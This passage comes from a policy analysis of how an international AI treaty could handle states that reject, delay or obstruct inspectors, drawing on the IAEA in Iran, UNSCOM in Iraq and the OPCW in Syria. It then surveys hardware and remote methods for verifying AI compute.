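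The September 2026 vote also shows that the word "shall" does not by itself ensure prompt action. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, but it put off the report three times and made it almost 15 months later, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). An AI treaty that copied "shall refer" from the Chemical Weapons Convention without adding a deadline could allow similar delays.

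### Iraq and teams chosen without consent

Iraq had no right to refuse inspectors. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and created its own inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). On 29 October 1997, Iraq announced that it would no longer accept Americans on UNSCOM's teams. On 12 November, the Council unanimously condemned the decision in resolution 1137, demanded that Iraq reverse it, and imposed a travel ban on the officials responsible. Iraq expelled the Americans the next day. UNSCOM then withdrew most of its other inspectors rather than continue without the Americans. About a week later, after Russian mediation, Iraq let the Americans return with the rest.

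By withdrawing, UNSCOM kept Iraq from benefiting from inspections by a weakened team. The tactic suited Iraq's case because the Council would not lift its oil embargo until inspectors had confirmed disarmament. A state that wanted no inspections and needed nothing from the inspectors would have welcomed the withdrawal. An AI inspectorate could use the same tactic when a state needs its approval, for example to start a large training run under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

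Iraq had some reason to distrust the Americans. UNSCOM borrowed many of its inspectors from governments, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that United States intelligence had used the commission to spy on Iraq. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees.

The Council's resolution 1441 of November 2002 gave Iraq no say in choosing inspectors. Under paragraph 7, UNMOVIC and the IAEA would determine the composition of their own teams and fill them with "the most qualified and experienced experts available". The IAEA needs Iran's consent for every inspector, but it did not need Iraq's. Inspectors returned to Iraq that November and worked there until shortly before the American-led invasion in March 2003.

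An AI treaty could use the same sentence, but Iraq's circumstances would be hard to reproduce. It had lost a war, was under sanctions and faced another invasion. The Security Council could not impose such a rule on the United States or China, because each can veto its resolutions. Both would have to agree to it before knowing which inspectors they will want to exclude.

### What should start a referral

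A treaty can remove the Director-General's discretion by specifying when a case must go to the governing body. The simplest trigger is a count, which anyone can check from the state's letters. With a threshold of five new objections in a year, Iran's 38 in 2007 would have triggered a referral, but its two in 2010 and two in 2025 would not have. A threshold based on the total number of inspectors excluded would have triggered one in 2010, because Iran was already excluding more than 40.

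Amano's remark about quality and experience suggests a trigger based on lost skill. The secretariat would keep count of the specialists each state still accepted and refer the case when too few remained for the year's work. The threshold needs a margin. In the inspectorate with 12 training-run specialists, a state that rejected a third of them, about the proportion Iran removed from the core group in 2023, would leave eight. Eight can cover the ordinary workload, so a trigger based on failed inspections would not lead to a referral. If the threshold included the reserve of two specialists, the fourth objection would start a referral.

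Iran's removal of two inspectors in 2010 suggests another trigger for referral. If an inspector has reported a suspected violation in the past six months, say, any objection to that inspector should go to the governing body, even if it is the state's first. Otherwise, other inspectors will learn that they can lose their access for writing a critical report. The period should begin when the inspector first records a suspicion with the secretariat, because a state could guess from the inspector's questions what the report will say and object before it is finished.

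If the treaty sets several triggers, the first one met should apply. Once the secretariat's records showed that it had been met, the case would go on the council's agenda without a vote or a decision by the Director-General. The state could dispute the count or the classification of an inspector as a specialist before the council, but the timetable should keep running meanwhile.

Automatic referral would leave less room for quiet diplomacy, which came closer than the Board's resolutions to restoring the inspectors' expertise in Iran. The treaty could still allow some diplomacy by closing the case whenever the state readmitted enough inspectors or accepted replacements with the same skills. A government could then back down without losing a vote, and the Director-General could negotiate with a fixed deadline.

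### How long to wait, and who works meanwhile

Iran removed IAEA inspectors in September 2023. Grossi addressed the Board about it 67 days later, at its November meeting, and the Board took another 196 days to call on Iran to take them back. A training run could start and finish in that time, so an AI council would have to decide between regular sessions. Governments have accepted much shorter deadlines. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the council has 24 hours to seek consensus on changes to technical rules, and then it votes.

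Objections to a name on a standing roster are less urgent. A workable rule might give the secretariat two days to refer a case and the council 14 more to decide it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an objection to a designated inspector takes effect only after 30 days, so the inspector could keep working while the case was decided, without any special provision. A newly proposed inspector would wait the same 30 days, then start work unless the council had upheld the objection.

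This rule is hard on a state that discovers a real spy after using all its peremptory objections, which are meant for such cases. A different interim rule could follow the draft treaty's emergency procedure, under which the Director-General can change certain technical limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. An objection above the state's limit could likewise suspend the inspector immediately, but lapse after 16 days unless the council upheld it.

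Suspending the inspector until the council decides would protect an honest state better, but a cheating state could use the rule to keep a specialist away during the two weeks that mattered, then object to another specialist as each suspension ended. Letting the inspector work is probably the better rule for AI, because evidence of a training run may soon disappear. To reduce the risk to an honest state, the secretariat could send the inspector only to sites they have already visited, accompanied by the state's officials, until the council decides. If it has scheduled an inspection elsewhere that needs the inspector's skill, that inspection should take priority over this restriction.

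### Votes, abstentions and defaults

The Executive Council in the web draft would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten seats would go to states elected for two years, spread fairly among the world's regions. Each member would have one vote, and no member would have a veto. The council would make most decisions by majority, but would need a two-thirds majority to appoint or recall a Director-General.

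Suppose a state passes its limit and the council has to rule on the objection. Five members want to uphold it, five want to overrule it and five abstain. A motion needs a majority to pass, so the result depends on which motion the council votes on. A motion to overrule the objection would fail and the inspector would stay out, but a motion to uphold it would also fail and the inspector would go to work.

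| Rule | Result of the 5–5–5 vote | What the objecting state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Objection stands unless 8 of 15 members overrule it | Inspector stays out | Eight members who support it, abstain or stay away |
| Objection lapses unless 8 of 15 uphold it | Inspector works | Eight votes |
| Objection lapses unless 10 of 15 uphold it | Inspector works | Ten votes |
| Objection lapses unless the council upholds it by consensus | Inspector works | No member against it |

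If all 15 members vote for or against, one side always gets at least eight votes, so it makes no difference whether eight are needed to overrule an objection or to uphold it. The choice matters when members abstain, because both sides can then fall short of eight. Abstentions are common in disputes of this kind. Eight of the 34 governments that took part in the IAEA's vote of September 2026 abstained.

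Under the draft treaty, changes to technical rules fail by default unless a majority of those present and voting accept them, but there is no default for objections to inspectors. If the same rule applied to proposals to overrule an objection, a tied vote would keep the inspector out. The draft also requires a quorum of two-thirds of the members, or ten out of 15, so six governments could prevent any decision by staying away. A default for objections should therefore apply whenever the deadline passes without a valid decision.

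The last rule in the table applies reverse consensus, which the World Trade Organization uses for rulings in trade disputes. Under the trade agreement that the WTO replaced in 1995, member governments had to adopt a ruling by consensus, so the government that had lost could block it. WTO members now adopt a panel's ruling within 60 days unless the losing side appeals or every member present agrees to reject it. The government that won would have to agree to the rejection, and members have never rejected a ruling this way.

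Reverse consensus is the strongest default short of abolishing objections, but states can still block decisions it doesn't cover. Appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body still needed ordinary consensus, and the United States blocked the system by withholding its consent to them. Under an AI treaty, a state that could no longer win a vote on its objections might hold up the budget or the Director-General's appointment instead.

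It might also give the council's members too much power over each other. In a trade dispute, the government that prevents a ruling from being rejected has already won its case before a panel. In an inspectorate, any member could defeat an objection merely by opposing it, without having proved anything. If the United States exceeded its limit on objections to exclude a suspected Chinese agent, China could ensure that the agent was admitted. Requiring ten votes to uphold an objection would be safer. A state with a convincing case could still win, but the votes of its closest allies would not be enough.

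The objecting state should not vote on its own objection. In the 5–5–5 example, it is presumably one of the five that want to uphold the objection. Without its vote, the count is five to four for overruling, so a simple majority of those voting would overrule the objection. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has such a rule. When the OPCW's Executive Council considers stopping a challenge inspection, neither the state that requested it nor the state facing it takes part. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the Council's members vote to stop it, whereas the web draft requires a majority in favour before a challenge inspection can proceed.

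Excluding the objecting state from the vote would not work in the version by Scher and colleagues, where the United States and China initially make up the whole council, because its rival would then decide alone. If both voted, they would probably deadlock. One possible solution is to borrow from INFCIRC/153's rules for other disputes between the IAEA and a state. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third as chair. If a side has named nobody within 30 days, or the two arbitrators cannot agree on a chair within another 30, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. Two of the three arbitrators are enough for a binding decision. An AI treaty would need to shorten those periods to a few days, or have the arbitrators in place before any dispute began.

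### Councils and powerful states

The governments on a council may protect an ally or avoid offending a country they depend on. This is the main reason to doubt that referral would restrain the states that matter most in AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states don't ask for formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator is backed by a great power. They therefore want unusual patterns in computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

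Their argument also applies to objections, which they don't discuss. If the Director-General had to choose when to refer the United States or China, he might never do it. If a set number of objections or the loss of a skill from the inspectorate triggered the referral automatically, nobody would have to accuse the state. Governments might still be unwilling to vote against a powerful state, but they wouldn't have to if an objection lapsed unless ten members upheld it. A nervous government could then abstain without helping the objecting state, which would need ten governments willing to support it publicly.

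Russia and China both voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council but could not block the referral, because no member of the IAEA's Board has a veto. But both have vetoes in the Security Council, which would have to approve any sanctions. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, who called the referral "an exercise in futility" for that reason. An AI treaty should therefore let its own council's decisions take effect directly and specify in advance the penalties for defying them, so that enforcement doesn't depend on a later vote in another body.

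An objection by a great power would be harder to overcome. Iran had powerful friends, but the Board was not trying to force an inspector on Russia or China, and Iraq had no ally willing to block resolution 1137. The United States or China could lose a vote in an AI council and still keep the inspector out, but the vote would change the state's legal position. In 2023 Grossi had to concede that Iran was using a right the agreement gave it, but a state that kept out an inspector after its objection had lapsed would be breaking the treaty. The other parties could then apply the agreed penalties without first proving why it had objected.

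## Blocking inspectors without formally rejecting them

A limit on objections restricts only the formal refusals that a state sends to the secretariat. The state still controls its borders, laws and police, and has power over the companies on its territory. It can use any of these to keep out an inspector it has officially accepted, and a strict limit gives a determined state more reason to do so. The inspector could run into trouble as early as the visa application.

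### Visas and the Syrian case

Paragraph 10 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. The state must issue them within 30 days of acknowledging the list of inspectors, which is also the deadline for objecting to anyone on it. An inspector who already holds a visa can travel at short notice.

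The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, has a similar rule in Article 12. A state must issue a multiple-entry visa within one month of a request. The visa must last at least a year, and the state must renew it for as long as the inspector remains designated. Paragraph 10, which covers visas for OPCW inspectors, doesn't mention renewal. An OPCW inspector with a seven-year term could need four two-year visas, so the state would have three more chances to delay after issuing the first.

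Neither rule specifies what happens if the visa never arrives. This became a problem in Syria in 2021. In 2014, the OPCW had set up a group of experts, later called the Declaration Assessment Team, to check that Syria had declared its chemical weapons fully (OPCW, 2023). The team held its 24th round of consultations in Damascus in February 2021. The OPCW proposed the next round for 18 May to 1 June, but Syria did not reply until 16 August. It then offered dates in October and refused a visa to one expert, who had been to Syria more than 20 times, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021).

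Syria told the Security Council that the expert had not been objective and could easily be replaced, according to the United Nations' *Syria's Declaration of Compliance Still Not in Accordance with Chemical Weapons Convention*. The OPCW maintained that Syria had no right to decide who was on the team, as Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reported. The Director-General argued that the Convention and Security Council resolutions obliged Syria to accept the people he designated. He would not send the team until every member had a visa.

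He offered a short meeting in The Hague instead, but warned that the team could not visit sites, collect samples or interview the people concerned from there. Visa delays had also left the OPCW's Damascus office without staff for a total of three months that year. In 2022, according to the United Nations, Syria demanded that the expert be excluded even from a limited round of talks in Beirut.

The OPCW then tried to work around the refusal. In May 2022 it proposed continuing by letter, although it knew from experience that letters achieved less than visits. In September it sent a list of the documents it needed, and by June 2023 it had received none, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2023). It also sent smaller teams without the expert in January and April 2023, and the April team took samples at two sites.

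Those samples contained unexpected chemicals, which suggested that Syria might have hidden some of its activities. On 4 October 2023 Syria was still insisting on its conditions. The OPCW gave it the sample results the next day, and on 9 October Syria agreed to a full round without conditions, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2023). After a gap of more than two and a half years, the round took place from 30 October to 5 November with all the required experts, according to the United Nations' *‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist in Syria’s Dossier on Dual-Use Chemical Agents*.

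The timing suggests that Syria changed its mind because of the sample results, but it may also have hoped to avoid a vote by the Convention's members. On 30 November, the members called on states to prevent transfers of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria.

The OPCW refused to replace the expert, upholding the principle that Syria could not choose the team. But the team made no visits for almost two years, and a smaller team then found important evidence without the expert. An AI inspectorate in the same position should probably send the rest of the team at once, keep demanding the expert's visa, and state in its report which skills were missing. This would work less well if only the missing expert knows what evidence to look for, because chemists can analyse a sample after the team returns only if somebody on the team knew to take it.

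### Counting a late visa as an objection

A treaty could count a state's failure to issue a visa on time as an objection to the inspector. Suppose a state may exclude five of the inspectorate's 12 training-run specialists. It has formally rejected four, and 30 days after receiving visa applications from the other eight, it has issued only five visas. The three missing visas bring its total to seven objections, two over the limit. The state would have to issue at least two more visas or formally readmit two of the people it rejected. Until then, the excess would go to the governing body under the ordinary rules on referral.

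The secretariat could apply this rule by checking dates, without proving why a visa was late. In the Syrian case, the OPCW would have recorded an objection in May 2021 if the 30 days had started when it first proposed the visit that April, instead of waiting until August for an answer.

However, the rule could also make a refusal lawful. If Syria had been allowed one objection, it could have kept the expert out by withholding the visa, and the OPCW could no longer have called this a breach. If a treaty allowed no objections to irreplaceable experts, withholding the visa would be a breach as soon as the deadline passed.

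An honest government may also miss the deadline because of a strike at a consulate or an incomplete application. The 30 days should start only once the application is complete, and a late visa should stop counting as an objection when the state issues it. A short grace period would cover minor mistakes. It would do little to help a state delay an inspection if inspectors applied for visas when they joined the roster, not when an inspection was imminent.

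The treaty needs a separate rule for visa renewals. If all 12 specialists received two-year visas on the same day, the visas would all expire together. A state that then took its full 30 days to renew them could keep every specialist out for a month without this counting as an objection. The secretariat could prevent this by applying 60 days before the visas expired. The state would then have to decide while the old visas still had a month left, and any refusal would count as an objection. The treaty should also count it as an objection if a state cancels a valid visa or turns an inspector away at the airport, and should prohibit both once the state has received notice of an inspection.

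Under this rule, a state that has exceeded its limit can still refuse an inspector a visa if it accepts the penalties. A treaty could go further by abolishing visas for inspectors and requiring border officials to admit anyone with a certificate of designation. The state would already have had 30 days to check the person's background. It could still turn the inspector away, but it could no longer blame visa delays.

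### Iran's law on inspections

A government can also pass a law requiring its approval for every visit. Because no inspector is rejected by name, a law like this may not show up in a count of objections. Iran's parliament passed one on 25 June 2025, after the Israeli and American attacks, and the president signed it on 2 July. According to the IAEA (2025), the law suspended cooperation with the agency until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. The foreign minister said that Iran remained committed to its safeguards agreement but would channel cooperation through the council for safety and security reasons (The Irish Times, *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister*, 2025).

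According to the IAEA (2025), the agency stopped inspections when the attacks began on 13 June, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. The law therefore did not cause this first interruption.

On 8 September, Grossi responded to Iran's law by telling the IAEA Board, "While national law may create obligations domestically, it cannot do so for the IAEA," according to Iran International's *Iran's law on restricting IAEA work cannot bind agency, Grossi says* (2025). This follows a general principle of international law that a state can't use its own legislation to excuse breaking a treaty. But Grossi also described the new system of political clearance as one of the obstacles to an agreement on resuming inspections. By then the agency had missed checks on highly enriched uranium that it was supposed to make every 30 days.

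Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant at the end of August. On 9 September, IAEA head Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. The nuclear committee of Iran's security council approved the agreement, and the council warned that new hostile acts would end it, according to Eghtesad Online's *Iran Warns IAEA Deal Will Be Voided If Hostile Actions Recur* (2025).

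Access then improved for a few months. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged nuclear facility at least once since the attacks, except a power plant under construction at Karun, according to Newsday. They had not seen the damaged sites. Iran had told the agency on 2 February that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression.

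Another war began on 28 February. By June, inspectors had visited only Bushehr since the agency's February report (The Pioneer's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s been unable to inspect Iranian facilities*). In the autumn, Grossi told the Security Council that inspectors had been ready to return for many months, but that Iran had not let them into even the undamaged facilities, apart from Bushehr (Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*). In November, a deputy foreign minister said that Iran would keep inspectors out of the damaged sites until its conditions were met and the war had ended permanently (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*).

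The wars make it hard to isolate the law's effect. Iran had real security worries, and the damaged sites may have been dangerous to enter. But the law also let a political body decide when inspections resumed and which sites they covered. Grossi's reply settled the legal question but did not restore access.

An AI treaty could state that an inspection needs no further approval once the secretariat has given notice. If a state's approval law held up a team of six past the deadline for access, the secretariat could count the delay as six objections, one for each inspector. That would immediately exceed most reasonable limits on objections and send the case to the governing body. If the secretariat had withdrawn its inspectors for safety, it should start counting only when it offers to send them back.

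In Iran's case, this rule would have distinguished the first weeks, when the agency itself stayed away, from the later months, when its inspectors were ready to return. It probably would not have opened the damaged sites, because counting objections puts little pressure on a state unless penalties follow automatically. Wasil notes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024) that Russia's support protected Syria from stricter measures in the Security Council.

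### Security clearances

An inspector with a visa may still need permission to enter the site. A data centre that does military work might admit only people with a security clearance from the host government. If that government grants clearances only to its own citizens, the requirement excludes every foreign inspector. If it vets foreigners too, it can take months over each application and refuse it without giving a reason, which in effect gives the government an unlimited right to object to inspectors.

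The Chemical Weapons Convention limits how long a state can delay inspectors after they arrive. If they need help reaching the site, the state must help them get there within 12 hours of entering the country, and they have a right to "unimpeded access". They must follow the site's safety rules, but the pre-inspection briefing may last no more than three hours. An AI treaty should have a similar time limit, because a site could otherwise require a week of safety training.

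The state's security service should vet inspectors during the 30 days the state has to object to a name on the roster. After that, designation should count as clearance for every site the treaty covers. If the service needed more time, the state could use one of its peremptory objections and withdraw it when the vetting was finished. Slow vetting would then reduce the number of other people the state could exclude.

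States may still refuse to let a general clearance cover their most secret military sites. Negotiating special access rules for those sites in advance would be better than letting officials at each site decide which inspectors they trust. A government could escape the rule altogether if it could reclassify an ordinary data centre as military after receiving notice of an inspection, so the parties should fix the list of special sites before any inspection.

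### Harassment and prosecution

A government can also make the work so unpleasant or dangerous that inspectors decline to go. Police might search an inspector's hotel room, or a prosecutor might threaten a charge of espionage. In Iran's case, Grossi rejected what he called "an absurd narrative" that IAEA data had helped the attackers. A government that believed such a story, or pretended to, could accuse individual inspectors.

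Paragraph 11 of the Convention's inspection rules gives inspectors much of the protection that diplomats have. The state may not arrest or detain them, and their papers, correspondence and living quarters are inviolable. They may use codes to communicate with the secretariat. They are immune from prosecution while in the country, and remain immune afterwards for their official acts.

That last protection would matter in AI, where former inspectors may return to the industry and travel on business to a country they once inspected. The country could not prosecute a former inspector for reading training code during an inspection, but it might be able to prosecute one who later passed the code to a new employer, because that would not be an official act.

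Honest states need some remedy against inspectors who spy or steal. A state that suspects an inspector of abusing his or her privileges must consult the Director-General. Under paragraph 14, the Director-General may waive an inspector's immunity if keeping it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the treaty's operation. If immunity could not be waived, states would have more reason to reject in advance any inspector they had doubts about.

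The rule for late visas would work badly for arrests. If detaining an inspector only used up one objection, a state with objections to spare could arrest someone without exceeding its limit. The treaty should always treat detention as a breach, penalize it more heavily than an excess objection, and keep the inspector designated. Lesser harassment is harder to prove. The secretariat could record each incident and report it to the governing body. It could also let a frightened inspector withdraw, and count the withdrawal as an objection by the state only after confirming what happened.

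Immunity also doesn't protect inspectors from pressure outside the legal system, such as hostile press coverage or a warning to their relatives. Sending inspectors in pairs and rotating them between countries would reduce the pressure on any one person. However, rotation requires more inspectors, and there may be too few specialists to supply them.

### Private data centres

A treaty binds states, but companies own many of the data centres that AI inspectors would need to visit. A government could issue every visa on time, then claim that it had no power to intervene when an owner turned the inspectors away. It might even have encouraged the owner to refuse. Each state would therefore need a law requiring private operators to admit inspectors, and should pass it before the treaty takes effect there.

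The United States has such a law for chemical inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Officials first ask the owner for consent and, if refused, apply to a judge for a warrant. Deliberately refusing entry or obstructing an inspection is illegal. But the Act lets the president deny an inspection if he determines that it may threaten national security. The Convention has no such general exception, so Grossi's answer to Iran would apply here too. An AI treaty would need to rule out such exceptions in national laws.

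A law on AI inspections would have to cover everyone who controls access to the computers. One company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent the chips to train a model. The law should oblige all three to cooperate, and protect the owners from lawsuits by customers whose confidential data the inspectors see. It would also have to let staff answer inspectors' questions despite confidentiality clauses in their contracts.

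Judges would have to issue warrants quickly. If a judge took three days, the state would miss the 24-hour deadline for challenge inspections in MIRI's web draft, even if its officials had acted in good faith. The law could limit the judge to checking that the secretariat's notice was genuine and that the treaty covered the site, and require a decision within a few hours.

Penalties also need to be high. Suspending the operator's licence to run its chips would probably cost the operator far more than a fine, and would also stop any training run it was trying to hide.

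A company may have a fair complaint about a particular inspector, such as one who used to work for its main competitor. It should raise this with its government when the roster arrives, and the government can decide whether to object. The company should have no veto of its own. If it turns away an inspector at the gate, the treaty should count that as an objection by the state, unless the state gets the inspector inside before the deadline for access. The government would then have a reason to enforce its law promptly.

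Inspectors would find it harder to reach data centres in countries outside the treaty. When a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a facility in a non-member country, it must take "all necessary measures" to ensure that the host accepts the inspectors. If the host refuses, the member has to show that it tried. An AI treaty with the same rule would be easy to evade, because a state could put its chips in a friendly country that had not joined. The treaty could prevent this by forbidding members and their companies from keeping or renting large numbers of chips in places where inspectors have no right to go.

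## Whether remote and hardware-based checks make inspectors' identity matter less

A state can reject an inspector or delay a visa only because the inspector has to enter the country. It can't use visas to block a power meter that is already running in a data centre, and the meter's readings are the same whoever collects them. If devices could do most of the checking, a state would gain less by keeping particular people out.

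Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom states send to each other. The IAEA keeps cameras and seals at nuclear facilities between visits, and the test ban treaty's organisation has a monitoring network of 337 facilities. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, using data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with visits as a backup. But cameras and seals have not made the IAEA's inspectors interchangeable, as Grossi's reaction to Iran's removal of inspectors in 2023 showed.

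### Which tasks a device can do

An AI inspectorate would have four main tasks, and devices suit some of them better than others.

| Task | What devices can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Watch the doors and read chips' digital identities | The first count, and random checks later |
| Confirming the wiring | Show whether anyone has changed it | Tracing cables at installation and after repairs |
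| Checking what the chips computed | Estimate the amount of work, and keep records for later tests | Reviewing the software that does the checking |
| Judging a model or research plan | Run standard tests | Deciding what an unexpected result means |

Counting hardware starts with a declaration. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that data centres could submit a confidential list of all their hardware, much as nuclear facilities list their material. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to require such lists. A treaty with an inspectorate would create a body with that power.

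*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a registry that gives every AI chip a unique identity. Somebody would still have to check the registry against the machines. Some chips contain a secret digital key that could identify them, although experts disagree about how secure such keys are. A cheaper method is to glue glitter to the chip and photograph it. The pattern is very hard to copy, so a later photograph shows whether it is still the same chip.

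Wiring matters because a large training run usually needs fast connections between many chips. *Article VII* of MIRI's web draft would let the inspectorate restrict those connections to help it distinguish permitted use of existing models from prohibited training. A technician with a building plan can trace the cables, and seals and cameras can then show whether anyone has touched them.

An inspector in a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computation, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Even a specialist in disguised training runs would learn little from walking past the racks. The specialist needs logs, code and measurements, and can study them outside the inspected state. This is the main reason to expect monitoring devices to make a state's objections to inspectors less harmful.

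Judging a model or a research plan is the hardest task to automate. A chemical inspector checks whether a substance is present, but an AI inspector would also have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out. An automated test can measure whether a model completes a set task, but its designers can't anticipate every danger, and a research plan may describe something that no existing test covers.

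### How the main methods work

The simplest device is a power meter. Training a large model takes a lot of electricity, usually at a steady rate for weeks or months, and an inspectorate can roughly estimate the number of calculations from the energy used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and judged power monitoring already deployable for coarse detection. But inspectors can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone, and Ansari found no published figures on how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

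Combining power readings with data on network traffic and chip activity gives better results. Software using these signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But these tests were cooperative, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator trying to evade it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also lists this among the core difficulties of verification.

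Sensors can also serve as an accounting check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose adding up the computing that a state's declared work should have required and comparing it with the total estimated from sensor readings. A gap could mean undeclared work. But a state could blame the gap on inefficiency unless the inspectorate knew how efficiently the declared work could have run. Baker and colleagues list working this out as an open research problem. Very detailed power readings can also reveal secrets about the state's work, though Harack and colleagues consider aggregated readings safe.

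A more informative method records the data moving through a data centre without showing it to the inspectorate. A device on a network cable copies the traffic, and the state stores the copies. The device also runs the data through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters. Changing any part of the data would almost certainly change the string, and nobody can practically recover the data from the string. The inspectorate receives only the strings, which cryptographers call commitments, and the time of each. It can later pick a string and demand the original data, which the state must supply to a secure facility. If the facility computes a different string from that data, the state has not supplied the true record.

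*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device of this kind for the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not yet tested one. They assume that somebody watches the site for other connections. A state might also hide information in the answers its AI models give to customers, which they regard as the main problem left to solve.

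A commitment fixes the record, but the record could still describe the work falsely. The inspectorate can test this by running part of the declared work again, with the same code, data and settings, and comparing the results. *Article VII* includes this among its methods. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so the test must tolerate small discrepancies, which a cheating state could exploit. Cankaya and colleagues cite software, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2026, that makes the results of a large commercial model repeatable. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

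States would hesitate to send training code to a facility that a rival controls. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre, run by a third country or an international institution. Both sides would inspect and monitor it, and normally nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each side might also keep the power to erase the data centre's memory in an emergency. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but some security problems have no publicly known solution.

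Inside the neutral data centre, confidential computing would keep each side's data secret from the other. Chips with this feature protect data while they process it, and can send a signed statement of which program they are running. The state loads its model, the inspectorate loads its secret tests, and both review the program that will apply the tests to the model and release only the result. Harack and colleagues see potential for a rapid rollout, because leading chips such as Nvidia's H100 already have the feature. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They want carefully vetted, openly published designs, and warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. Part of the difference may be that Harack and colleagues assume that inspections and continuous monitoring protect the hardware from physical attack.

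In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could work without much of this protection. It is a mathematical proof that a computation followed certain rules, and it reveals nothing else about the computation. For now, such proofs take far too much computation to be practical. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a system for auditing training that works for models with up to 11.2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. An open model that Cankaya and colleagues use in one of their estimates has about 30 billion, nearly 2,700 times as many.

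The last method is to put the chips in a sealed enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes enclosures that show signs of tampering from those that respond by disabling the chip. The first kind could use the seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear inspections, and would be fairly simple to adapt. It works where inspectors can visit and where the treaty doesn't need to stop misuse immediately. The second kind needs fewer visits but more new technology. In the design from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a second processor shares the enclosure with the AI chip and signs statements about what the chip has done. Tampering with the enclosure wipes the secret keys needed for those signatures.

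Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. Harack and colleagues think devices placed outside the chips could be ready after perhaps several months of focused effort, although using them at scale needs more research. An AI treaty signed in the next few years would therefore depend mostly on equipment added to existing data centres, which people would have to install.

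### Installation and repairs

Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to work intensively when a data centre first joins the system, checking that the building, hardware and connections match the agreed design. After that, inspectors would return only occasionally, such as for hardware changes, random checks or challenge inspections.

They also consider it very unlikely that an inspector would learn highly sensitive information just by walking through a data centre. The inspector would see the layout, hardware and cables, which inspectors are there to examine anyway. An honest state would have less reason to object to this inspector than to one who reads its training code. The skills needed are also more common, so if a state rejected ten technicians who could trace cables, the secretariat could probably find ten more.

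In the earlier example, the inspectorate needs 350 specialist days a year and each of its 12 training-run specialists can give 50, so it can lose five of them. Suppose that 200 of those days go on logs and re-runs, which specialists could handle at headquarters. The remaining 150 days on site would need only three people, so the state could reject nine specialists without stopping the work, and those nine could still do the analysis at headquarters. This calculation leaves no reserve for illness or emergencies, but moving the evidence would make rejections less damaging even if people still had to do every task.

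Objections to inspectors would do the most damage during installation. If an inspector overlooks an extra cable then, later readings may miss everything that passes through it. An AI treaty should therefore allow temporary inspectors at this stage, as the IAEA's standard agreement does, and state clearly that the government can't refuse them.

Repairs might require more than occasional visits from inspectors. Cankaya and colleagues use failure records from one of Meta's training runs to estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Many of these would not require opening a sealed enclosure, but if one in ten did, the site would still have nearly ten such repairs a day. Harack and colleagues suggest that an inspector might have to watch each one, and call for research on how much of the operator's time this would take.

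A resident team, like the American inspectors at Votkinsk, could supervise the repairs without constant travel. Its members would need training but not rare expertise, so the secretariat could replace anyone the state rejected. If the treaty required a faulty chip to stay switched off until an approved inspector arrived, the state would also have a reason to accept inspectors quickly, because refusing them would delay its own repairs.

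### Random checks and the people who make them

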